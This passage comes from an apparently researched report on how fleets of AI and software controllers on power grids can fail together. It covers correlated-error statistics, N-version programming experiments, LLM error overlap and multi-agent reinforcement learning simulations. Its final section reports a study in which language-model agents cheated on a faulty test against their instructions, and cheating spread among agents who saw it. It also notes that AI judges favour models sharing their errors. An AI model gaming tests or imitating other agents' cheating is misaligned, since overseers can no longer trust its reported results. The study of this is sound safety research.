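Adding more and smaller sites does not solve the problem. If the same 3,000 MW is divided among 10,000 sites, the standard deviation falls from 13 to 4 MW when the sites are independent, but stays at 133 MW when their correlation is 0.1. Dividing the original fleet equally among five unrelated policies, each with a correlation of 0.1 among its own sites, would reduce the standard deviation from 133 to 61 MW. This reduction is the basic argument for limiting any one policy's share.

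Transmission lines already fail together far more often than they would by chance. Dobson and colleagues calculated that if lines failed independently, at most 0.2% of initial events would involve two or more lines. In the records, 8.4% involved exactly two. More than half of these pairs met at the same substation, probably because some substations disconnect two lines to clear certain faults. Pairs in separate parts of the grid were less common, but further outages followed 25% of them, compared with 16% of connected pairs. Storms account for some of that difference, since they caused a larger share of the separated pairs. The difference is still a reason for concern about controllers that share software across a wide area, because their failures would not be confined to one substation.

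The correlation does not determine how bad the worst case is. Two fleets can have the same average loss of 60 MW, the same correlation of 0.1 and the same standard deviation of 133 MW, and yet pose very different dangers:

- In one fleet, a hidden flaw trips every site in 0.2% of disturbances. Otherwise each site trips independently with a probability of 1.8%.
- In the other, 17% of disturbances are severe. Each site then trips independently with a probability of 11.8%, and no site trips in milder disturbances.

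The fleet with the hidden flaw loses 3,000 MW about once in 500 disturbances. If the sites were data centres in Texas, that would be more than the sudden loss of demand that ERCOT thinks would put the grid there at risk. The other fleet loses about 350 MW in a severe disturbance and almost never more than 500 MW. The next section covers measurements of how often AI models make the same mistake. These would need to include rare and stressful inputs to distinguish between such fleets.

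### Backups that share a flaw

Engineers at nuclear power stations have spent decades estimating shared failures, because their safety systems rely on duplicate pumps, valves and generators. Their simplest tool is the beta-factor model. If each of two devices fails with probability Q when called on, and a fraction β of those failures have a shared cause, then

probability that both fail = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

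The first term covers a shared cause that disables both devices, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide.

| Failure probability of each device (Q) | β = 0 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 | 100 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 21 in a million | 101 in a million | 1,000 in a million |

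Shared causes of failure matter more as individual devices become more reliable. If β is zero, making each device ten times as reliable makes the pair 100 times as reliable. At β = 0.02 the pair becomes only about 14 times as reliable, and at β = 0.1 about 11 times.

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1.1% of failure-to-start events in groups of two motor-driven pumps disable both pumps. Each of these events involves two pump failures, so they account for about 2% of all pump failures, and this share is β. When the cause is environmental, such as debris, heat or vibration, 3.5% of events disable both pumps. Analysts without suitable data have often assumed a β of around 10%.

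These figures come from machinery, which fails differently from software. Two pumps of the same model wear at different rates, but two copies of a program normally produce the same output from the same input, so an input that exposes a flaw will make both fail. For such a flaw, β is close to 1 and the backup adds nothing. This happened in Ohio in 2003, when FirstEnergy's backup server took over with the same stalled alarm program.

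Nobody appears to have a well-founded β for digital controls, even in nuclear plants. According to Ma and colleagues, the US nuclear regulator asked Idaho National Laboratory in 2024 to study whether operating records could support an estimate, and the work was still unfinished in July 2026. Even for machinery, data are becoming scarcer as plants improve. Recorded common-cause events fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020.

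For larger groups, the beta factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every device, according to *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from the software company PTC. This assumption is too pessimistic for most fleets, including the data centres in Northern Virginia, some of which stayed on the grid in July 2026.

### Controllers that correct the same error

Controllers can also destabilise a grid when every one of them works perfectly. Suppose N controllers all measure the same error, such as a 100 MW surplus, and each corrects a fraction k of it at the same moment. Together they remove Nk times the error, leaving

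next error = (1 − Nk) × current error

With k = 0.5, the surplus develops like this, with negative numbers for a shortage:

| Controllers | Multiplier | Error at successive steps (MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 | Settles |
| 2 | 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | Settles at once |
| 3 | −0.5 | 100, −50, 25, −12.5 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 4 | −1 | 100, −100, 100, −100 | Oscillates without end |
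| 5 | −1.5 | 100, −150, 225, −337.5 | Diverges |

The error shrinks only while Nk is between 0 and 2. In the previous section's Dutch example, 1,000 MW of equipment responded to a surplus of 500 MW, so Nk was 2 and the surplus became an equal shortage.

Adding a second controller improves the system, but adding a fifth makes it unstable, even though the fifth behaves as well as the first when tested alone. A developer who tuned a controller on a grid with no others would have good reason to choose k = 1, which removes the whole error in one step, but three copies of that controller would diverge.

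Buying controllers from different vendors doesn't help here. If the controllers correct different fractions of the error, the multiplier is 1 minus the sum of those fractions. Five controllers that correct 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 of the error therefore produce the same multiplier of −1.5 as five identical ones. The controllers do better when they act at different times. If each of the five acts in only half of the steps, chosen at random, the average multiplier is −0.25 and the error usually shrinks.

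The limit is stricter when controllers act on old information. If each controller responds to the error from one step earlier, the error settles only when Nk is below 1. Two controllers with k = 0.5, which previously removed the error at once, make it cycle endlessly through 100, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0. The Dutch grid operator's five-minute delay created this risk.

Errors cannot grow forever in a real grid, because batteries have a maximum output and power stations can change output only so fast. An unstable fleet's output would instead swing back and forth as far as the equipment allowed, until someone intervened or a relay disconnected something. Such a disconnection could turn the feedback problem into a cascade.

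### Where the models depart from real grids

*Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) acknowledges that a branching process does not directly represent the physics or mechanisms by which outages spread. The model also leaves out the grid's individual lines, so it can estimate how many will fail but not which ones. It therefore cannot show a utility where a cluster of similar controllers would do the most harm.

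More detailed models calculate how power flows after each failure. In *Cyber-physical cascading failure and resilience of power grid*, Islam, Lin and colleagues distinguish static models, which calculate only the steady flow after each failure, from dynamic models, which also follow how generators and loads behave between those steady states. Static models are faster but can miss what protection and control systems do in the meantime. Many static models use DC power flow, a simplification that treats voltage as constant. Such a model could not have reproduced the blackout in Spain and Portugal, where rising voltage drove the cascade.

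Models that include physics still require judgement. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (2026) presents a model in which the failure of one line can cause a second to fail only if it shifts enough power onto the second line. The analyst chooses this threshold, and a lower one allows more cascade paths and typically raises the estimated risk.

The records behind the estimates of λ also give times only to the nearest minute, which hides most of what fast controllers do. In Spain, the voltage rise and collapse took about 90 seconds. Under the rule that Dobson and colleagues used, disconnections at that pace would count as one stage with no propagation. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) begins to address this with a statistical model of the outage patterns that protection produces within that time.

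People also change the grid while analysts are measuring it. Operators can interrupt a cascade that lasts an hour, as they might have in Ohio, but not one that lasts seconds. Over 14 years a utility replaces equipment and corrects its worst lines, so λ averages over conditions that have since changed. A fleet of software controllers can change much faster, because one update can alter the trip probability, the correlation and the strength of response at every site overnight.

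Almost none of the parameters have been measured for AI controllers. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) lists cascading failure among systems of AI agents as an open research problem and calls for maps of how their parts depend on one another, but it gives no failure rates or correlations. The strength of response is probably the easiest parameter to measure, since a grid operator could create a small imbalance and record how much the whole fleet corrects. The operator would have to repeat the test as the fleet grew.

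The probability of a rare shared failure is much harder to measure. Line outages are common enough that Dobson needed only about 1.3 years of one utility's records to usefully estimate how far cascades spread. But the fleet with the hidden flaw would have an 82% chance of getting through 100 disturbances without a mass trip, even though the next one could disconnect all 3,000 MW. If the vendor then updated the software, the record of those disturbances would no longer describe the policy in use.

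## Experiments on whether different software and AI models fail together

How badly a fleet of controllers can fail depends on how often separately built controllers make the same mistake. Researchers have studied this in ordinary software since the 1980s and recently began studying it in AI models. Unlike blackout investigators, they can give every program the same input and vary who or what wrote it.

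### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming is a way to make software more reliable. Several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them give. Supporters of the method assumed the versions would fail independently, so a majority would rarely be wrong on the same input.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check radar data against 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27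 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted program. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict how often two or more failed on the same input:

expected shared failures = 1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁)

Here P₀ is the probability that no program fails on a given input, and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. If the programs failed independently, at least two would be expected to fail on 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

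Writing the programs at separate universities gave little protection against shared failures. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California programs failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds its numbers. At least two programmers overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line.

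The method's supporters objected, including Algirdas Avizienis, one of its main developers, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quote them as saying that the students who wrote the programs had followed a "casual programming process" and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. The critics believed that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

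Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had not published the failure rates needed to test independence. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities tested for independence and also rejected it. This account of the dispute comes from one side, but the NASA result is hard to dismiss because one of the critics helped produce it.

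Voting still improved reliability in the 1986 experiment. The programs failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and majority votes among three of them failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the votes would have failed on about one input in a million.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Two separately written programs then both fail on it with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

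probability that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

If programs failed independently, the probability that they fail together would be the first term alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice they fail together more often than that.

Suppose the average program fails on one input in 1,000. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together on one input in a million. Now suppose all the failures come from a difficult 1% of inputs, on which each program has a 10% chance of failing. Two programs then fail together on one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

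The difficult inputs for grid controllers are probably rare, stressful conditions, such as the repeated voltage dips in South Australia. Even vendors working in complete isolation could produce controllers that mishandle the same storm.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programmers who use different methods. They showed that programs fail together less often when different inputs are hard for each method. Their version replaces the variance with a covariance, which measures whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. If the covariance is negative, the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, as Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*.

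### Repeating the experiment with AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents, which use language models to write and test software. The agents ran 23 models between them, and each combination of agent and model tried to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

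| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a three-program majority vote | About 40 | 131 |

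Shared failures were 3.7 times as common as independence predicts, compared with about ten times for the students' programs in 1986. The lower ratio does not show that the AI programs were closer to independent, because it counts an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which 20 fail. In 1986, no more than eight programs failed together. In 2026, 21 programs failed at least once, and 121 of the 210 possible pairs among them failed on exactly the same inputs. This is possible only if 16 of the programs all failed on the same set of inputs, and the voting results imply that this set contained about 400 inputs.

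Matching failures occurred across different agents and all three languages, and most came from one geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them.

Ron and colleagues conclude that combining AI-written programs is useful. Voting among three programs eliminated the worst results, and no group failed on more than 419 inputs. But it reduced average failures only about threefold, compared with about 17-fold in 1986. Voting removes mistakes that only one program in a group makes, but a third of the AI programs shared the same mistake.

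*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) supports this result with a broader study. The researchers had 12 models write programs for 224 problems in five languages. Majority votes among three or five programs achieved 43–44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the figure fell below 30%. Changing the prompt, even to request unconventional solutions, made almost no difference.

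Nogueira and colleagues also tested edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, separately from ordinary inputs. Their overlap score rose from 2.04 on ordinary inputs to 3.39 on edge cases, partly because the score grows with the number of tests and there were more edge-case tests. Converted to correlation coefficients, the two scores are roughly 0.68 and 0.77. The remaining increase is modest, but greater overlap on edge cases is dangerous for controllers, which have to work together in unusual conditions.

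### When language models choose the same wrong answer

Two 2025 studies compared language models directly by looking at their answers to multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong:

agreement on errors = questions with the same wrong answer / questions both get wrong

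When two models on the HELM leaderboard both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average across 71 models, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Comparing against random choice somewhat exaggerates the models' similarity, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too.

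Models from the same company agreed more, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 points on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face data. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agree more, by about 5 points on the Hugging Face data and 13 or 14 points on HELM.

A buyer can't always tell from the vendors' names whether two models are alike. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

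Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which corrects for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer, calculated from each model's confidence in every option. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. For example, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3). If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity score is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

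Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that little of the trend comes from accurate models getting only the hardest questions wrong, where their mistakes would overlap.

In the same study, models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. If a grid company used one AI model to check another's actions, the checker would likewise tend to approve errors it would have made itself.

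### Whether the trend has continued

Later work only partly supports the finding that better models fail more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found stronger dependence among accurate frontier models than in their main group of ten judges, even when the models came from different providers. But in Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests, the stronger models failed less like other models, though programs from the same strong model still failed together. A multiple-choice question offers fewer ways to be wrong than a program does, so the effect of capability on shared errors may depend on the task. Neither kind of task closely resembles grid control.

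Choosing models from different families may also help less than the correlations suggest. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

probability that both accept it = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

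If two models each have a 20% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept a false claim 9.8% of the time. Replacing one with a model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26. If the new model is just as accurate, the rate at which both accept a false claim falls to 8.2%. If the new model's error rate is 25%, the joint rate is 9.5%, and most of the benefit disappears.

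Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared false acceptances rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A grid operator that required a second vendor could therefore lower the correlation but still have almost as many joint errors if the second vendor's controller were less accurate.

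### Many models, few independent opinions

When models vote as a panel, a standard formula converts their average correlation into an equivalent number of independent voters:

independent voters = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The denominator is the same factor by which correlation multiplied the variance of a fleet's losses in the previous section. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured 0.39 among nine models from seven families, making them equivalent to 2.2. At that correlation, even a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

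All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. The questions tested whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli also measured difficulty by how much those people disagreed, which explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with finer categories. Questions that are hard for AI models may be easy for people, so this result doesn't refute Eckhardt and Lee. But it does mean that engineers who ask only other engineers which conditions are difficult could miss the ones that make AI controllers fail together.

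An average correlation can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1%. Pairwise correlations would similarly miss the hidden flaw that trips a whole fleet once in 500 disturbances. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure.

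Numerical forecasts may be closer to what a controller uses than quiz answers are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three leading models on 568 questions and reports an average error correlation of 0.77, against the 0.1 to 0.3 it gives as typical for human forecasters. Some of this correlation comes from surprising events, which make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But surprises affect people too, so they probably don't explain the whole difference between models and people.

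### Why shared training data matters

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) show mathematically that models trained on the same data can fail together for two reasons. One is bad luck in the randomness that training usually involves, such as the model's starting values. Training again on the same data can then produce a model that doesn't share the failure. The other is that the data lack the relevant examples. Every model trained on them may then fail, and only more data will reliably help.

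For grid controllers, the missing examples would probably be rare disturbances. Suppose that one disturbance in 1,000 involves a rapid series of voltage dips, and several vendors train their controllers on the same 1,000 recorded disturbances. The probability that the records contain no such series is

0.999^1,000 = 37%

With 5,000 records it falls to 0.7%. If the series is missing, vendors can use different algorithms and still have no evidence of how their controllers should respond. A shared simulator could cause the same problem if its designers left out how real equipment behaves during repeated dips. Ghanem hypothesizes that measured overlap in data, model ancestry and training would predict joint failures better than vendor names do, but leaves this for others to test.

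### What a grid experiment would have to measure

These experiments show, across people, AI models and several kinds of task, that separate development does not make failures independent. But their correlations can't simply be put into a model of a grid, because every program or model received the same input. Controllers at different sites measure different voltages and manage batteries with different amounts of charge, so even identical copies might act differently, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco. Grid frequency and market prices are closer to a shared test input, because they reach thousands of sites in nearly the same form.

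The language models in these tests were also wrong far more often than a usable controller could be. The models Kohli tested were wrong on about 30% of questions, and correlations at that error rate may not apply to rare failures. The programming experiments are a better guide to rare failures because the programs in both the 1986 test and the AI replication failed, on average, on fewer than one input in 1,000. They still shared many failures.

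Most of these studies test whether a majority vote is right, but each controller on a grid moves its own equipment without a vote. A majority vote among the 48 AI-written programs would have been right on the inputs that only 16 of them got wrong. If 48 control policies with the same pattern of failures each ran an equal share of a 3,000 MW fleet, 16 of them would misdirect 1,000 MW at once on such an input.

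Direction and timing matter too. Two batteries that err in opposite directions partly cancel out, and the same mistake ten minutes apart may do no harm. An experiment on a grid, or a realistic simulation of one, would therefore have to add up the errors in megawatts at each moment:

combined error = sum over all controllers of (actual output − safe output)

A controller's safe output is hard to define because it depends on what the other controllers do. Researchers could calculate it using a central planner with data on the whole simulated grid. They could also record how many megawatts disconnect or change direction within the same second, without judging what each controller should have done.

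The experiment would need to apply the same disturbances to controllers that differ in one respect at a time, such as vendor, training data, simulator or base model. It should first replay each disturbance to each controller separately, to find errors that many of them share. It should then run the whole fleet together, so that each controller's actions change what the others observe. Both tests are needed because the first would miss the overshoot that happens when many controllers correctly respond to the same surplus, and the second alone would not show whether a failure came from a shared mistake or from the controllers' effects on one another.

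None of the studies described here tested grid controllers in this way. To have a 95% chance of seeing a rare flaw, one that trips the fleet once in 500 disturbances, researchers would need to run about 1,500 trials. A simulator makes that practical, provided that it includes the conditions that expose the flaw. Ghanem recommends measuring joint failure again whenever either of two systems changes its model, vendor or training. For a fleet that vendors update often, that would mean repeating the trials before each update.

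## Simulations and experiments with several learning controllers

Researchers can test a fleet of controllers on a simulated grid under disturbances that no operator would allow on a real one. As in the mathematical models, they can also vary the number of controllers, or how similar they are, while holding everything else fixed. The earliest of these studies simulated consumers that followed simple rules, and later ones used controllers that learn.

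### Consumers that follow a price

If electricity is cheaper when wind and sunshine are plentiful, flexible uses such as washing and heating should move to those hours and steady the grid. *Econophysics of adaptive power markets* (Krause, Börries and Bornholdt, 2013) tested this idea on a million simulated consumers. Each had a maximum price it would pay. When the market price fell to that limit, the consumer used one unit of electricity and lowered its limit, because its need was now smaller. While it waited, its limit occasionally rose.

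On average, 979 consumers used electricity at any one time. At rare low prices, that number rose to more than 100 times the average, or about a tenth of all consumers. The lowest 0.14% of prices accounted for 16% of all demand.

The consumers had different, randomly changing limits, but they still acted together. Many limits rose during long periods without a very low price, so the next very low price satisfied all of those consumers at once. Making the price steadier gave very similar results. Each consumer also had a good reason to wait, since consumers paid 35% less than the average market price.

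The relative peak would be smaller in a real grid, because the model leaves out inflexible demand. If flexible demand were 1% of average consumption, a hundredfold peak in it would roughly double total consumption. Krause and colleagues also fixed all the prices in advance, whereas in a real market a rush of demand would push the next price up.

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, included that feedback. In their model, the operator sets a price every five minutes, assuming that demand will stay at its latest level. A high price reduces demand, so the operator sets a low price for the next interval, and demand jumps. For small errors, this gives

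next price error = −(demand elasticity / supply elasticity) × current price error

Elasticity here is the percentage by which demand or supply changes when the price changes by 1%. If the ratio of the two elasticities is 1.2, a price that starts 10% too high will next be 12% too low, then 14.4% too high. Controllers produce the same kind of swing when they together over-correct a shared error.

Roozbehani and colleagues proved that the market settles if the ratio stays below 1 at every price. Their upper limit on volatility is proportional to 1 / (1 − ratio), so it is five times as high at a ratio of 0.9 as at 0.5. Forecasting demand from several past intervals instead of one did not reliably stabilise the market once the ratio passed 1.05.

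They also simulated a day on a grid with average demand of about 4,000 MW. When more than 90% of demand followed the price, prices were 51 times as volatile as when none did. In another simulation, in which about 30% of demand followed the price, volatility was 2.3 times as high. The two simulations also assumed different costs and preferences, but volatility still rose with the share of price-following demand in further simulations that varied this share separately. A small share had no severe effect. A trial with a few thousand homes could therefore go well and still be weak evidence about a grid on which most homes follow the price.

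Neither model includes power lines or protection relays, so neither can produce a cascade. The consumers in the models also cannot learn that they are causing the swings. The models show how large a disturbance consumers could create by following their own interests.

### Controllers trained as a team

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its policy to increase that reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several controllers in the same environment, so each one learns while the others are changing.

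Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, built a public test bench for this. It has three simulated local networks with between 6 and 38 solar inverters, each with its own controller. The controllers try to keep voltage within 5% of normal by producing or absorbing reactive power. All of them receive the same reward:

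reward = −(average voltage penalty) − α × (average reactive power used)

The weight α sets how much the controllers should limit their use of reactive power. Wang and colleagues compared seven learning algorithms and found that the design of the voltage penalty mattered. They chose voltage control partly because failures there are less serious than in other grid tasks. They considered the lack of transparency and guarantees an obstacle to using learned controllers where reliability is critical.

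Controllers can sometimes work without coordination. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) trained battery controllers on local data, then ran them independently. The controllers reduced voltage violations, although voltage at one point on the network still fell too low when the battery there reached maximum power.

*Scalable Voltage Control using Structure-Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes controllers in separate areas that were trained to cut off customers in an emergency after a fault. The area controllers alone might not restore voltage everywhere, but a higher-level controller trained alongside them could coordinate their cuts and keep voltage stable.

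Another design trains a controller for each generator. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) compared such controllers with two conventional designs on eight simulated faults. The conventional distributed controller never stabilised the generators, while the conventional central one always did but took 43 seconds on average. The learned controllers also stabilised the generators after a fault they had not been trained on, using far less power than the central controller. In federated learning, sites train on their own data and then combine what they have learned, usually into one shared model. This lets each controller benefit from the others' experience, but it could give every generator the same weakness.

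In most of this work, the controllers learn as a team with a common goal. Competing companies would more likely train their controllers separately, each for its own profit. The successes show what controllers can achieve when one designer trains them all, which is a much easier case than a grid where many vendors train their own.

### Replacing, copying or retraining one controller

Even a fleet that one designer trained will change over time, as owners replace broken equipment, add sites and install updates. The simplest change is the loss of a controller. *Consensus Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Control in Power Distribution Networks* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2020) describes voltage controllers designed to tolerate failures of communication or of individual controllers. The paper reports that the design was resilient and performed as well as a single learned controller for the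 whole network.

Training can also prepare a team to cope with losing members. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) trained simulated drones in teams of different sizes. The drones still performed well when some dropped out partway through a task, even if no drone had failed during training.

A controller that stays connected but behaves differently may be harder to accommodate than one that drops out. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 tests on 18 tasks, including three in voltage control and others involving traffic lights, robot hands and groups of drones. They trained controllers under ideal conditions, then disturbed the controllers' measurements, actions or environment. Some disturbances affected every controller slightly,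 while others affected one controller more strongly, for example by giving a random or harmful policy a 20% weight in its actions.

Teams that coped well with a small disturbance to every member did not reliably cope with a larger disturbance to one. A fleet could therefore pass a test with slightly noisy sensors at every site and still fail when one site received very different software. The single-controller disturbances were twice as strong, so the difference could come from their strength, their concentration on one controller, or both. A 20% weight is also a much milder change than a complete replacement.

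Li and colleagues also compared teams that shared one policy with teams whose members each learned their own. On average, sharing made teams perform worse under ideal conditions, cope less well with disturbances and recover less well afterwards. The researchers suggest that different points on a power network need different strategies, and that a shared policy relies on every other controller following it, which no longer happens when some are disturbed. In further analysis, however, they found that sharing helped when the controllers had the same kind of role. Identical batteries might therefore do better with a shared policy, at least under the conditions tested.

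These results do not show that adding copies of a trained controller to a grid is safe. The number of controllers in each test stayed the same after training, but adding copies increases the total response to any shared signal.

No published study appears to have retrained one controller on a simulated grid, left its neighbours unchanged and checked whether the grid stayed stable. The closest evidence comes from the cooperative card game Hanabi. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hengyuan Hu and colleagues trained pairs of programs that scored about 24 out of 25 together. When programs from separate training runs of the same algorithm played together, they scored only a few points. Each pair had developed its own conventions for what a move meant.

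Two batteries could develop a similar convention. Suppose they train together on a grid that often has a 100 MW surplus, and battery A learns to absorb all of it while battery B waits. A's owner then retrains it in a simulator with a partner that always acts first, so A learns to wait. On the real grid, neither battery now responds to the surplus. If B's owner had retrained B to act and A had not changed, both would absorb 100 MW and create a 100 MW shortage. In either case, the retrained battery could have performed better in its owner's tests.

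### What a simulated grid leaves out

Success on a small network may not carry over to a slightly larger one. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) tested controllers that reroute power by changing connections inside substations. For comparison, it also tested simple controllers that always choose the action with the best immediate result. On a network with five connection points and simulated attacks on its lines, the simple controllers kept the grid running for 83% of the available time, and for all of it when a coordinator chose among their proposals. On a network with 14 connection points, they kept the grid running for less than 8% of the time, with or without the coordinator.

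Learning can also become unstable. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put 20 controllers and a manager on a grid with 14 substations, compared with thousands in a national grid, and training needed special measures to stay stable.

Many simulators also leave out the events that turn a disturbance into a cascade. Wang and colleagues' test bench, like other static models, calculates only the steady flow of power after each set of actions, so it cannot show relays disconnecting solar plants in the following second.

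The simulated controllers may also have little in common with the ones companies install. Australian battery software, for example, aims to earn money for its owner, often with a conventional optimiser, so simulated inverters that share a reward for good voltage are a poor guide to how it would behave.

Simulations can still identify conditions that make a fleet dangerous, such as the share of demand that follows one price, but they cannot show how often a real fleet would reach those conditions. Researchers can also vary how similar the controllers are, but they have done so only to a limited extent. Li and colleagues compared shared policies with separate ones, but none of these studies gradually raised one vendor's share of a fleet to find the point at which a disturbance becomes a cascade.

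### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Unlike inverters, language model agents can influence one another by reading one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct answer would fail. Agents could submit a correct answer anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

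In many of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' work before submitting their own. The results below are for one OpenAI model across several experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
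| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. In each network, one agent always cheated, 64 always submitted honest work, and the other 191 could do either. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from the honest agents kept it at 12%.

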